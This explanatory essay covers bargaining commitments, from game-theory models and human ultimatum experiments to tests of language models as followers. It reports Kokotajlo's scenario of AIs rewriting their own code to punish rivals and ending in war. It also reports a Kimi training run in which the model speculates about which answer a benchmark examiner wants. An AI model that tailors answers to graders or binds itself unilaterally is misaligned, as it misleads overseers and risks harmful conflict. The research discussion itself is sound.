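After a deadlock, both players would like to undo their commitments, but they disagree about how, because each way out leads to a different division. One method is to persuade the opponent that his commitment doesn't apply. The opponent needs an excuse to back down that doesn't make his next commitment look worthless. For example, a union that has pledged to link wages to productivity may accept less if someone shows that productivity has several meanings.

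### What the bargaining models predict

Vincent Crawford began the formal study of such collisions in 1982. According to Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, bargainers in Crawford's model may try to commit and may later back down. If neither tries, or both back down, they receive a division that the model fixes in advance, like the $5 each in the example above.

Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model shows why the chance that a commitment fails can make aggressive commitments harder to avoid, even though one might expect it to make deadlocks rarer. Suppose each attempt to commit to demanding $9 succeeds with probability q, and a player whose attempt fails is free to give way. Against an opponent who also attempts to commit, a player whose own attempt succeeds expects 9 × (1 − q) dollars, while one who remains free expects q + 5 × (1 − q). The committed player expects more whenever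 q is below 4/5.

A player should therefore try to commit even if the opponent is certain to try too. If attempts succeed half the time and both players try, they deadlock a quarter of the time and each expects $3.75. A player who didn't try would expect only $3. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) reports that deadlock can be unavoidable in the 2008 model if commitments are irreversible, cheap and uncertain to succeed, and players can attempt them only before talks begin.

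Miettinen and Perea drop the assumption that commitments last. Two bargainers take turns proposing a division. Before each proposal, both can commit at a small cost to a minimum share, but these commitments expire if the round ends without a deal. The ability to commit shifts the advantage from the player who proposes first to the player who responds first.

The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, because she can propose the division she wants. The responder can commit to the largest share she would give him now rather than wait for the next round, and she offers him that share. Suppose they are dividing $10, and both value $10 next round as much as $9 now. Without commitments, the first proposer would get about $5.26. With nearly costless commitments and many possible rounds, she gets about $4.74 and the responder $5.26. They agree at once, because commitments that expire so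 soon can't keep them deadlocked.

Very weak commitments also do little damage, but they can still affect the division. Tatur points to the Greek debt talks of 2015. In May, prime minister Alexis Tsipras insisted that his government would not give way on pensions and labour rules. In July he accepted an €86 billion rescue on terms that broke almost all of his "red lines".

In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to commit to it, but their attempts rarely succeed, and neither can see whether the other's did. They start with slightly incompatible prices and nearly always compromise. As the chance that an attempt succeeds shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. If both value money in the same way and are equally able to commit and to haggle, this is an even split.

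When the buyer and seller differ in their ability to commit, the split depends on the ratio of those abilities. Suppose the seller's attempts succeed 3 times in 1,000 and the buyer's succeed once in 1,000. In the model, the seller then gets about $7.50 of a $10 surplus. A seller who refuses to compromise risks losing $7.50 with probability 0.1%, or 0.75 cents on average. A buyer who refuses risks losing $2.50 with probability 0.3%, which is also 0.75 cents. At an even split, the seller would risk less than the buyer by refusing, so she could push the price up.

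Dutta's model gives a similar result for different reasons. When conceding becomes very costly, only one division remains, and it matches the Kalai bargaining solution, which fixes the ratio between the two players' gains. If both players care about money in the same way and are equally patient, a player whose costs of conceding are three times the other's again gets $7.50 of $10.

The Kalai and Nash solutions differ when the players value the prize differently. In Dutta's example, two equally patient players with equal costs of conceding divide 100 chips. If each can exchange a chip for $1, both solutions give them 50 chips each. If one player can get $3 per chip instead, the Nash solution still gives each 50 chips, but the Kalai solution gives that player 25 and the other 75, so that each receives $75.

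Dutta also finds that strangers may not agree at once. They can begin with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds, though the delay has a limit. Bargainers in this model get another chance after every failure, unlike the players with crossed letters.

### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that advanced AI systems would be closer to the players with the letters. He considers agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents are "bullies" because they make threats whenever threats are likely to work, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore wants to bind itself before it learns that another agent has done so.

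Clock time matters less than what each agent knows when it commits. An agent that commits late can still win against one that learns of the commitment before making its own. This creates a danger that agents will commit before thinking carefully, because thinking about others can also reveal their commitments.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two artificial general intelligences that each change their own code to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope for. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

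Two players who mean only to be fair can still end up in conflict if they commit to different reasonable standards. Suppose they divide $10, but the first can use at most $6. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, $6 and $10, so it gives them $3.75 and $6.25. If the first player has committed to punishing any demand above $5 and the second to insisting on $6.25, they fight over the $1.25 difference.

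Kokotajlo expects the objection that a clever AI wouldn't make such a foolish commitment, and replies that the race to commit first pushes it to commit before it becomes wiser. He isn't very reassured that people rarely make brutal threats, because an AI could bind itself by altering its code, could prove that it had done so, and might have less reason to fear retaliation or protect its reputation. He says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

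*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argues that a superintelligent AI can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided that it doesn't look at the other side first. Two AIs that do this will choose demands close to an even split, because each knows that the other is choosing without looking.

The post proposes partial punishment instead of total deadlock, to limit the damage from small mistakes. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Both finish with 47%. If both demanded 55%, each would finish with 35%, and if both demanded 60%, with 20%. Each point of overlap destroys three points of pie, so the rule helps much only if the demands are nearly compatible.

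The post's author soon found what might be a fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rival that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. The AI would avoid some conflicts and, by its own reasoning, wouldn't encourage anyone to be stubborn. But if AIs add such exceptions, rivals that blindly commit to harsh demands do well, and the race to commit first returns. A commenter argued that refusing unfair demands still deters them, because refusal punishes the earlier decision to become stubborn. That works only if those who make the decision somehow take the later refusals into account.

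### Slowing commitments down and softening conflict

One remedy is a compulsory delay. Suppose the two players dividing $10 must register their commitments on a shared system, and no commitment becomes binding for an hour. If both demand $9, they discover the clash before either is bound. The system lets only the player who registered later make their final decision conditional on the other's, so that player can withdraw if the earlier one doesn't, and take $1 instead of nothing. Players still race to register first, but losing the race no longer leads to deadlock. The difficulty is stopping players from binding themselves outside the system.

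The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, raises another problem in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two are incompatible. But that promise gives its rival a reason to demand more, so an AI may prefer a commitment it can't withdraw.

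The agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division first. For example, they could keep their demands but settle any deadlock by the result of a simulated war instead of a real one. Or an AI could give its successor a surrogate goal, something harmless that the successor cares about slightly more than its original goal. A rival would then threaten the surrogate, and carrying out the threat would destroy nothing of real value. The successor gives in just as often as before, so a surrogate goal makes threats less destructive without improving the follower's terms.

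Making deadlock less harmful can make it more common and leave both players worse off. Suppose that in the $10 game a deadlock now leaves each player with 50 cents. If each still commits 80% of the time, each expects $2.12 instead of $1.80. But committing is now less risky, so in the new equilibrium each commits about 89% of the time and expects only $1.44.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognizes this danger. An agent has a reason to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. Agents can ensure this by each making the same demands as if the other had refused to join. DiGiovanni and others (2024) show that agents would each choose to take part if they commit at the same time and certain assumptions about their beliefs hold. Whether this holds when one agent can announce its commitment first is an open question.

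Timing may matter for surrogate goals too, since they arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The agenda warns that a well-meant rule against an AI changing its values without human approval could stop it from adopting a surrogate goal when no humans are left to approve the change.

### A causal AI that could go first

A CDT agent that has learned of a binding demand for $9 accepts the remaining dollar. Before it learns of such a demand, it has reason to make one itself, because its commitment can cause an uncommitted opponent to give way. An AI that uses CDT is therefore a reliable follower only if it learns of the leader's commitment before making its own.

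Suppose the AI could commit to demanding $9 now, or first check whether the other player has already done so. Checking takes time, and the other player might commit in the meantime. Let r be the chance that the other player has already committed, and s the chance that a player who hasn't will do so during the check. If the AI commits without checking, it expects 9 × (1 − r) dollars. If it checks, it gets $1 if the other player has committed by the end of the check, and otherwise commits and gets $9, so it expects 1 + 8 × (1 − r)(1 − s) dollars. Committing without checking is better if s is greater than r/(8 × (1 − r)).

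| Chance that the other player is already bound | The AI commits without checking if the chance of being beaten to it during the check is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 50% |

Even if the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player is already bound, it should commit without checking when checking carries more than a one-in-eight chance of letting the other player commit first. It then has a 50% chance of getting nothing. Kokotajlo's race can arise between players who are neither spiteful nor stupid, as long as checking first is slightly risky.

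A leader who wants to exploit a CDT agent should therefore make its commitment known as early as it can, since an agent that doesn't know about it may make a commitment of its own. The leader would also prefer to face an AI that can't bind itself at all, perhaps because its developers don't let it change its own code or sign contracts. Developers who want to protect such an AI could set its minimum terms themselves and publish them before anyone makes it an offer. This wouldn't help against a leader who had already bound itself. If Yudkowsky is right about successors, it also wouldn't help against a leader who refuses to respect commitments that a causal reasoner made.

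Two CDT agents with the same opportunity are in a worse position. Suppose they are copies of one deterministic program and each thinks there is an even chance that the other will commit. Each therefore expects to do better by committing, so both commit and get nothing. An EDT agent that knew it faced its own copy would take its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, and an FDT agent would treat the two choices as one. Either kind of agent would wait, and each copy would get $5.

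## How people and AI models behave as followers

A leader who expects the follower to best-respond can lose money when the follower doesn't. Economists have studied how people behave as followers since the early 1980s. Researchers have only recently begun testing language models in this role, and there is much less evidence about them.

### People who turn down money

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum game experiment and published it in 1982 as *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*. Students in Cologne formed 21 pairs, and each pair divided a sum of 4 to 10 German marks. The proposers offered about 37% of the sum on average, and the most common offer was half. A week later, after time to think, the same students offered about 32%. Responders refused several offers that would have paid them money.

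*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refused less often when the sum being divided or the share offered was larger, and more often when they had to say in advance which offers they would accept.

Generous offers in the ultimatum game don't show that proposers are generous, because a purely selfish proposer who knew how often responders refuse low offers would offer about $4 of $10. Colin Camerer's survey of the field, *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), reports that responders refuse about half of offers below a fifth of the sum. A proposer who offers $1 of $10 therefore expects about $4.50, while one who offers $4 is seldom refused and expects nearly $6.

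Most of these experiments used small sums, so refusing a low offer cost responders little. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen, Seda Ertaç and colleagues went to villages in northeast India, where they could afford to offer sums from 20 rupees to 20,000, about 1,600 hours' pay. They pointed out to proposers in the instructions that a responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, which led to many low offers. As the sum grew, responders became less likely to refuse the same percentage, and at 20,000 rupees only one responder in 24 refused. Turning down a tenth of that sum would have cost a villager about 160 hours' pay. Earlier experiments with larger sums had found little change, but none had combined such high stakes with so many low offers.

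People also care how an offer came about. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between only two divisions of 10 points, one of which was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder.

| The proposer's other option | Responders who refused 8 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
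| None (8 and 2 was the only division) | 18% |
| All 10 for the proposer | 9% |

A best-responder would take the 2 points in every row. Once the leader has made a demand, a causal follower ignores how it came about, but people plainly don't. Their concern with how a demand came about may help a leader who uses Schelling's agent with fixed instructions, because the agent could not have made a kinder offer. It won't help if the responder blames whoever wrote the instructions.

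People also differ from place to place. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small societies, where average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake. The lowest came from the Machiguenga, farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, who hardly ever refused an offer. A leader who had learned about followers from students in Cologne would have offered a Machiguenga farmer much more than necessary.

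### Followers who punish a leading firm

Huck, Müller and Normann (2001) tested Stackelberg's prediction directly in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot*. In some markets two subjects chose quantities at the same time, and in others one chose first and the other saw that choice before choosing. Some subjects met a new rival in each round, while others kept the same one.

Their market was the quantity market we have been using, with outputs doubled and profits quadrupled. Theory predicts that each firm makes 8 units if they choose at the same time, and that the leader makes 12 and the follower 6 if they choose in turn. When rivals changed, leaders made about 10.2 units on average and followers about 8.3.

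| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, both choose at once | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Predicted, one firm leads | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| Observed averages | 10.2 | 8.3 | 56 | 46 |

The observed profits here are approximate because they are calculated from average outputs. Total output was higher than in the simultaneous markets, as the theory predicts, and buyers gained, but the leader earned less than it would have if nobody had led.

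The follower's best response to 10.2 units is 6.9. By making 8.3 instead, the follower reduced its own profit by about 2 points and the leader's by about 14. The follower can punish the leader at little loss to itself because small departures from its best output barely reduce its profit. In our smaller market, a follower that answers the leader's 6 units with 4 instead of 3 gives up $1 and costs the leader $6.

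Huck and colleagues attribute the followers' behaviour to a dislike of earning less than the other player. Given how followers replied, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theoretical optimum. To work out how strong the followers' dislike of being behind has to be, suppose the follower in our market counts each dollar by which the leader is ahead as a loss of a few cents, and the leader knows this and chooses its output accordingly.

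| What the follower feels it loses per dollar behind | Leader's best output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 3.0 | $18.00 | $9.00 |
| 5 cents | 5.7 | 3.3 | $17.18 | $9.82 |
| 10 cents | 5.5 | 3.5 | $16.50 | $10.50 |
| 20 cents | 4.0 | 4.0 | $16.00 | $16.00 |

A mild dislike of being behind is enough to wipe out the whole advantage of leading in this market. Once the follower's dislike exceeds about 14 cents for each dollar it is behind, the leader does best by making 4 units, as it would without commitment. The dislike would have to be much stronger for a responder to refuse $3 of $10, since the responder would be giving up $3 to punish a proposer who is $4 ahead.

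Santos-Pinto reports that subjects who choose their own timing mostly play as if they had moved simultaneously. Followers' resentment also helps explain this result, because few people would want to move first if it didn't earn them more.

Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist*, had groups and individuals play a Stackelberg market. They found no significant difference when the market ran once, but when the same players met repeatedly, groups strayed further from the textbook outcome than individuals did. In earlier experiments with other games, groups had calculated more coolly than individuals. The Stackelberg results give a leader little reason to expect a company to be a better best-responder than a person, but the evidence is limited. Hörtnagl et al. (2019), in *Competing for market shares*, still called experimental work on commitment scarce and pointed to only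 a few tests.

### Language models as responders

A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, by Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023), was among the first papers to test such models in the ultimatum game. The largest model tested accepted and refused offers at roughly the rates people do. Smaller models' answers hardly depended on the offer.

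Later experiments usually ask the model for a threshold. In the basic prompt of *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the model is the responder and must state the smallest part of $100 it would accept. Other versions give the model a persona or change the form of the answer. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same question but requires the answer to be only a whole number, so the model cannot reason in its visible answer.

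A best-responder would answer $1, or $0 if it breaks ties in the proposer's favour. A higher answer is hard to interpret, because the model may be acting on a concern for fairness or copying the human subjects whose results appear in its training text. It could also be reasoning like an FDT agent that expects the proposer to have predicted its threshold, though prediction appears in neither prompt. People reject more offers when they state a threshold in advance than when they face an actual offer, so these answers may also overstate what a model would refuse if it faced one.

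The wording of a prompt can also influence a model's answer. The basic prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* illustrates the rules with a responder who accepts $40. This is close to the average human offer, and a model could reuse the figure as its own offer.

Instructions about character probably matter even more. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports 2,700 simulated ultimatum games between models told to be greedy, fair or selfless. Two of the six models, o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models behaved more as the experimenters expected people to when prompted to think about what the other player believed, and the reasoning models did less well without such prompts.

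That experiment measured models against human behaviour, so a model could score badly by being a good best-responder. It does show that whoever writes a model's instructions can largely decide what kind of follower it is. A company could tell its purchasing agent to refuse any unequal split, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) suggests that the public wouldn't mind. People judged a refusal by a model acting for a human to be no less appropriate than a refusal by the human. They judged low offers in the dictator game, where the other side can't refuse, more harshly when a model made them.

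Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues (2025) added threats and promises of tips to difficult test questions for AI models and found no significant effect on accuracy overall. This may not show how models would respond to a leader's threat, which is meant to make the follower do something it would rather not do, because the models were presumably already trying to answer correctly.

All of these experiments with AI models used imaginary dollars. Human subjects took real money home, and in India the amount they stood to lose changed how they played. A model loses nothing by writing "reject", and its answer shows how it continues a story about a game. It may or may not act the same way when spending its owner's money.

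### How many steps a model thinks ahead

Economists describe limited strategic reasoning with levels. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, a level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on. The usual test is the beauty contest, in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, level 1 picks about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but human guesses average about 37.

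Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a language model plays at a fixed level of reasoning, which depends mainly on its size and on the kind of game it recognises. He tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 in the beauty contest and in a repeated public goods game. A model picked nearly the same number every time, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Raising the randomness of the model's output widened the spread around that number but did not produce a mixture of levels.

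The link between model size and depth of reasoning is weaker than the summary suggests. In the beauty contest, larger models guessed lower at most settings, but only after Teo excluded two of the six sizes, including the largest, which almost always answered 44.44. The remaining four were in the expected order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

The public goods game provides more evidence about followers. Four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed, and a selfish player gives nothing whatever the others do. In one part of the experiment, Teo told the model the others' average contribution and asked for its reply, which put the model in a position close to that of a follower who has seen the leader's move.

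The largest model raised its contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for every token the others added. Many people do the same. Teo calls this a best-response function, but in money terms it is reciprocity, because a best-responder would have contributed nothing, whatever the others gave. A leader could profit from such a follower by committing to a generous contribution.

The models also did not reason back from the end of the game. People gave about 0.9 tokens less each round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. In nearly every setting, the largest model kept contributing about as much as before even when it was told that this was the last round, where cooperating could gain it nothing more.

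Qwen 2.5 is several generations old, and the largest version Teo used is small by current standards. Stronger models come closer to the selfish prediction. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. He also cites Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models contribute less to public goods than other models.

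This is the best evidence, though indirect, that reasoning models are closer to best-responders than earlier models. A player in the last round is in much the same position as the ultimatum responder, because no later round can reward restraint. But a model might keep its own tokens in the last round and still refuse an insulting offer.

Depth of reasoning matters less to a follower than to a leader, because the follower has already seen the commitment and needs only to compare its own payoffs. In the beauty contest, by contrast, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and so has to predict what everyone else will do. Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found that strong models guess about 18, which is too low to do well against people whose guesses average 37, since two-thirds of 37 is about 25.

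### What models say about decision theory

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a set of questions for AI models about problems like Newcomb's. Some have an answer that every decision theorist would accept, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. Others ask for the model's own view where theorists disagree. Models from different developers gave quite different views, and models that did better on the factual questions leaned more toward evidential decision theory.

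The current version, DTBench, has 407 factual questions and 130 about attitudes, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Random guessing scores 40% on the factual part. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. So the best models know what a causal agent would do, but that is no evidence that they are causal agents themselves.

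The link between skill and a preference for evidential decision theory (EDT) also appears in newer models. The correlation is about 0.97 among Anthropic's models and much weaker among OpenAI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests, and the company found the same pattern.

A model that scores as evidential on DTBench may really favour FDT, because EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on most of the questions. The difference matters to a leader because, of the two, only an FDT agent would refuse a visible demand that rests on an accurate prediction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked outright which theory is correct.

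Simpler surveys point the same way. jacktlab, in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, asked several models whether they would take one box or two, with web search turned off, and they all chose one. *Every Major LLM Is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* repeated the question with seven models of early 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and got the same answer. ("Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability.)

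That survey also included a case in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The models chose to smoke. EDT, at least in its simplest form, recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence that one has the gene. CDT recommends smoking, but it also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Only FDT matches all of the models' answers.

The models may have picked up those answers from their training data. Commenters on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name few philosophers would use, and framed the problem as causal against evidential decision theory. Both habits are typical of LessWrong, the online forum where supporters of functional decision theory have argued for it for years. A model trained on hundreds of posts in favour of taking one box may repeat the conclusion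 without applying the reasoning to a bargain that doesn't resemble Newcomb's problem.

The answers also change with the wording. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked plainly, but one box when told to set aside what most philosophers think. The same model endorsed FDT, which takes one box, 100 times out of 100.

Some questions about attitudes may measure something else. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one in which a programmer asks an AI assistant to check a learning program, and the assistant notices that the program will make an agent behave more like a causal reasoner. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Claude Opus 4.7 answered no four times out of four. This counts as the causal answer, but it could equally reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties to its user.

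### What happens when the points count

Reward during training is the nearest thing a model has to a payoff. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes the experiment most directly relevant to followers, in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on games against copies of itself.

In each game, a player could give up one point to give its copy two. If both cooperated, each gained 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it gained 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The copies had the same weights and prompt, so they were likely to choose alike. Under evidential decision theory, a player should therefore cooperate, while under causal decision theory it should defect, because defecting brings one more point whatever the copy does.

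The researchers drew 16 answers at a time and graded each one by its average payoff against the other 15. They then reinforced each answer according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. If 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages about −0.07, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though each answer would earn 1 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

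Early in training, Kimi reasoned that defecting was better whatever its copy chose, but also that the copy would reason the same way, and in the published example it cooperated. Training ran for 70 steps, until the behaviour settled. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and 2 moved the other way.

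Kimi agreed that it was irrational to cooperate with a twin 0 of 20 times before training and 18 of 20 times afterwards. But mentioning LessWrong was enough to bring back the old reasoning. When asked whether the forum recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training.

Kimi was also told that LessWrong users overwhelmingly take one box, then asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. It chose CDT 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards. One long chain of reasoning published with *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* includes speculation about whether the question came from a benchmark and which answer the examiner was looking for. A leader who asked a model how it would respond to an ultimatum might likewise get the answer that seemed most likely to satisfy an examiner,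 rather than an accurate prediction of the model's response.

The researchers present this as a demonstration that such an effect is possible. Ordinary training is unlikely to include games like these, the pressure toward CDT may be weaker and noisier elsewhere, and a developer could perhaps train the effect away. But the worry has some theoretical support. The researchers cite a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues about learning programs that estimate the value of each action from experience. When the reward depends on the program's general policy as well as its action, programs that explore enough can settle only on the kind of policy CDT recommends. A developer could therefore end up with a follower that acts more as CDT recommends without having chosen that behavior.

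### Whether any model is known to be causal

The leader's argument holds only if the follower actually chooses its replies by reasoning causally about its own payoff, and the leader can be confident of this before committing. No current AI system is known to choose its replies this way. The strongest models mostly say they favour a theory other than causal decision theory (CDT), and their answers depend on how the question is asked. In the one experiment that moved a model toward CDT, the model afterwards gave non-causal answers when the prompt named a particular website.

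A leader may still do well against a model that professes FDT. The model may accept a low offer because it doesn't connect the offer with Newcomb's problem, or because it sees no sign that the leader predicted its reply, in which case FDT also recommends accepting. It might also refuse an offer that all three theories recommend accepting, because its instructions or training favour fairness.

When the follower is an open model like Kimi, the leader can test copies of it to estimate how often it will refuse each offer. Suppose the leader tries each offer on 1,000 copies, and 60% accept $1 of $10, 75% accept $2 and 95% accept $3. Offering $1 then earns the leader $5.40 on average, offering $2 earns $6, and offering $3 earns $6.65, so it offers $3 and demands $7. A sensible proposer uses refusal rates in the same way with people, and the leader doesn't need to know the model's decision theory.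 The estimate is less reliable the more the test differs from the real encounter. If the follower's owner has added an instruction never to accept less than $4, the 1,000 copies answered a different prompt, and the follower will refuse the $3 offer, leaving the leader with nothing.
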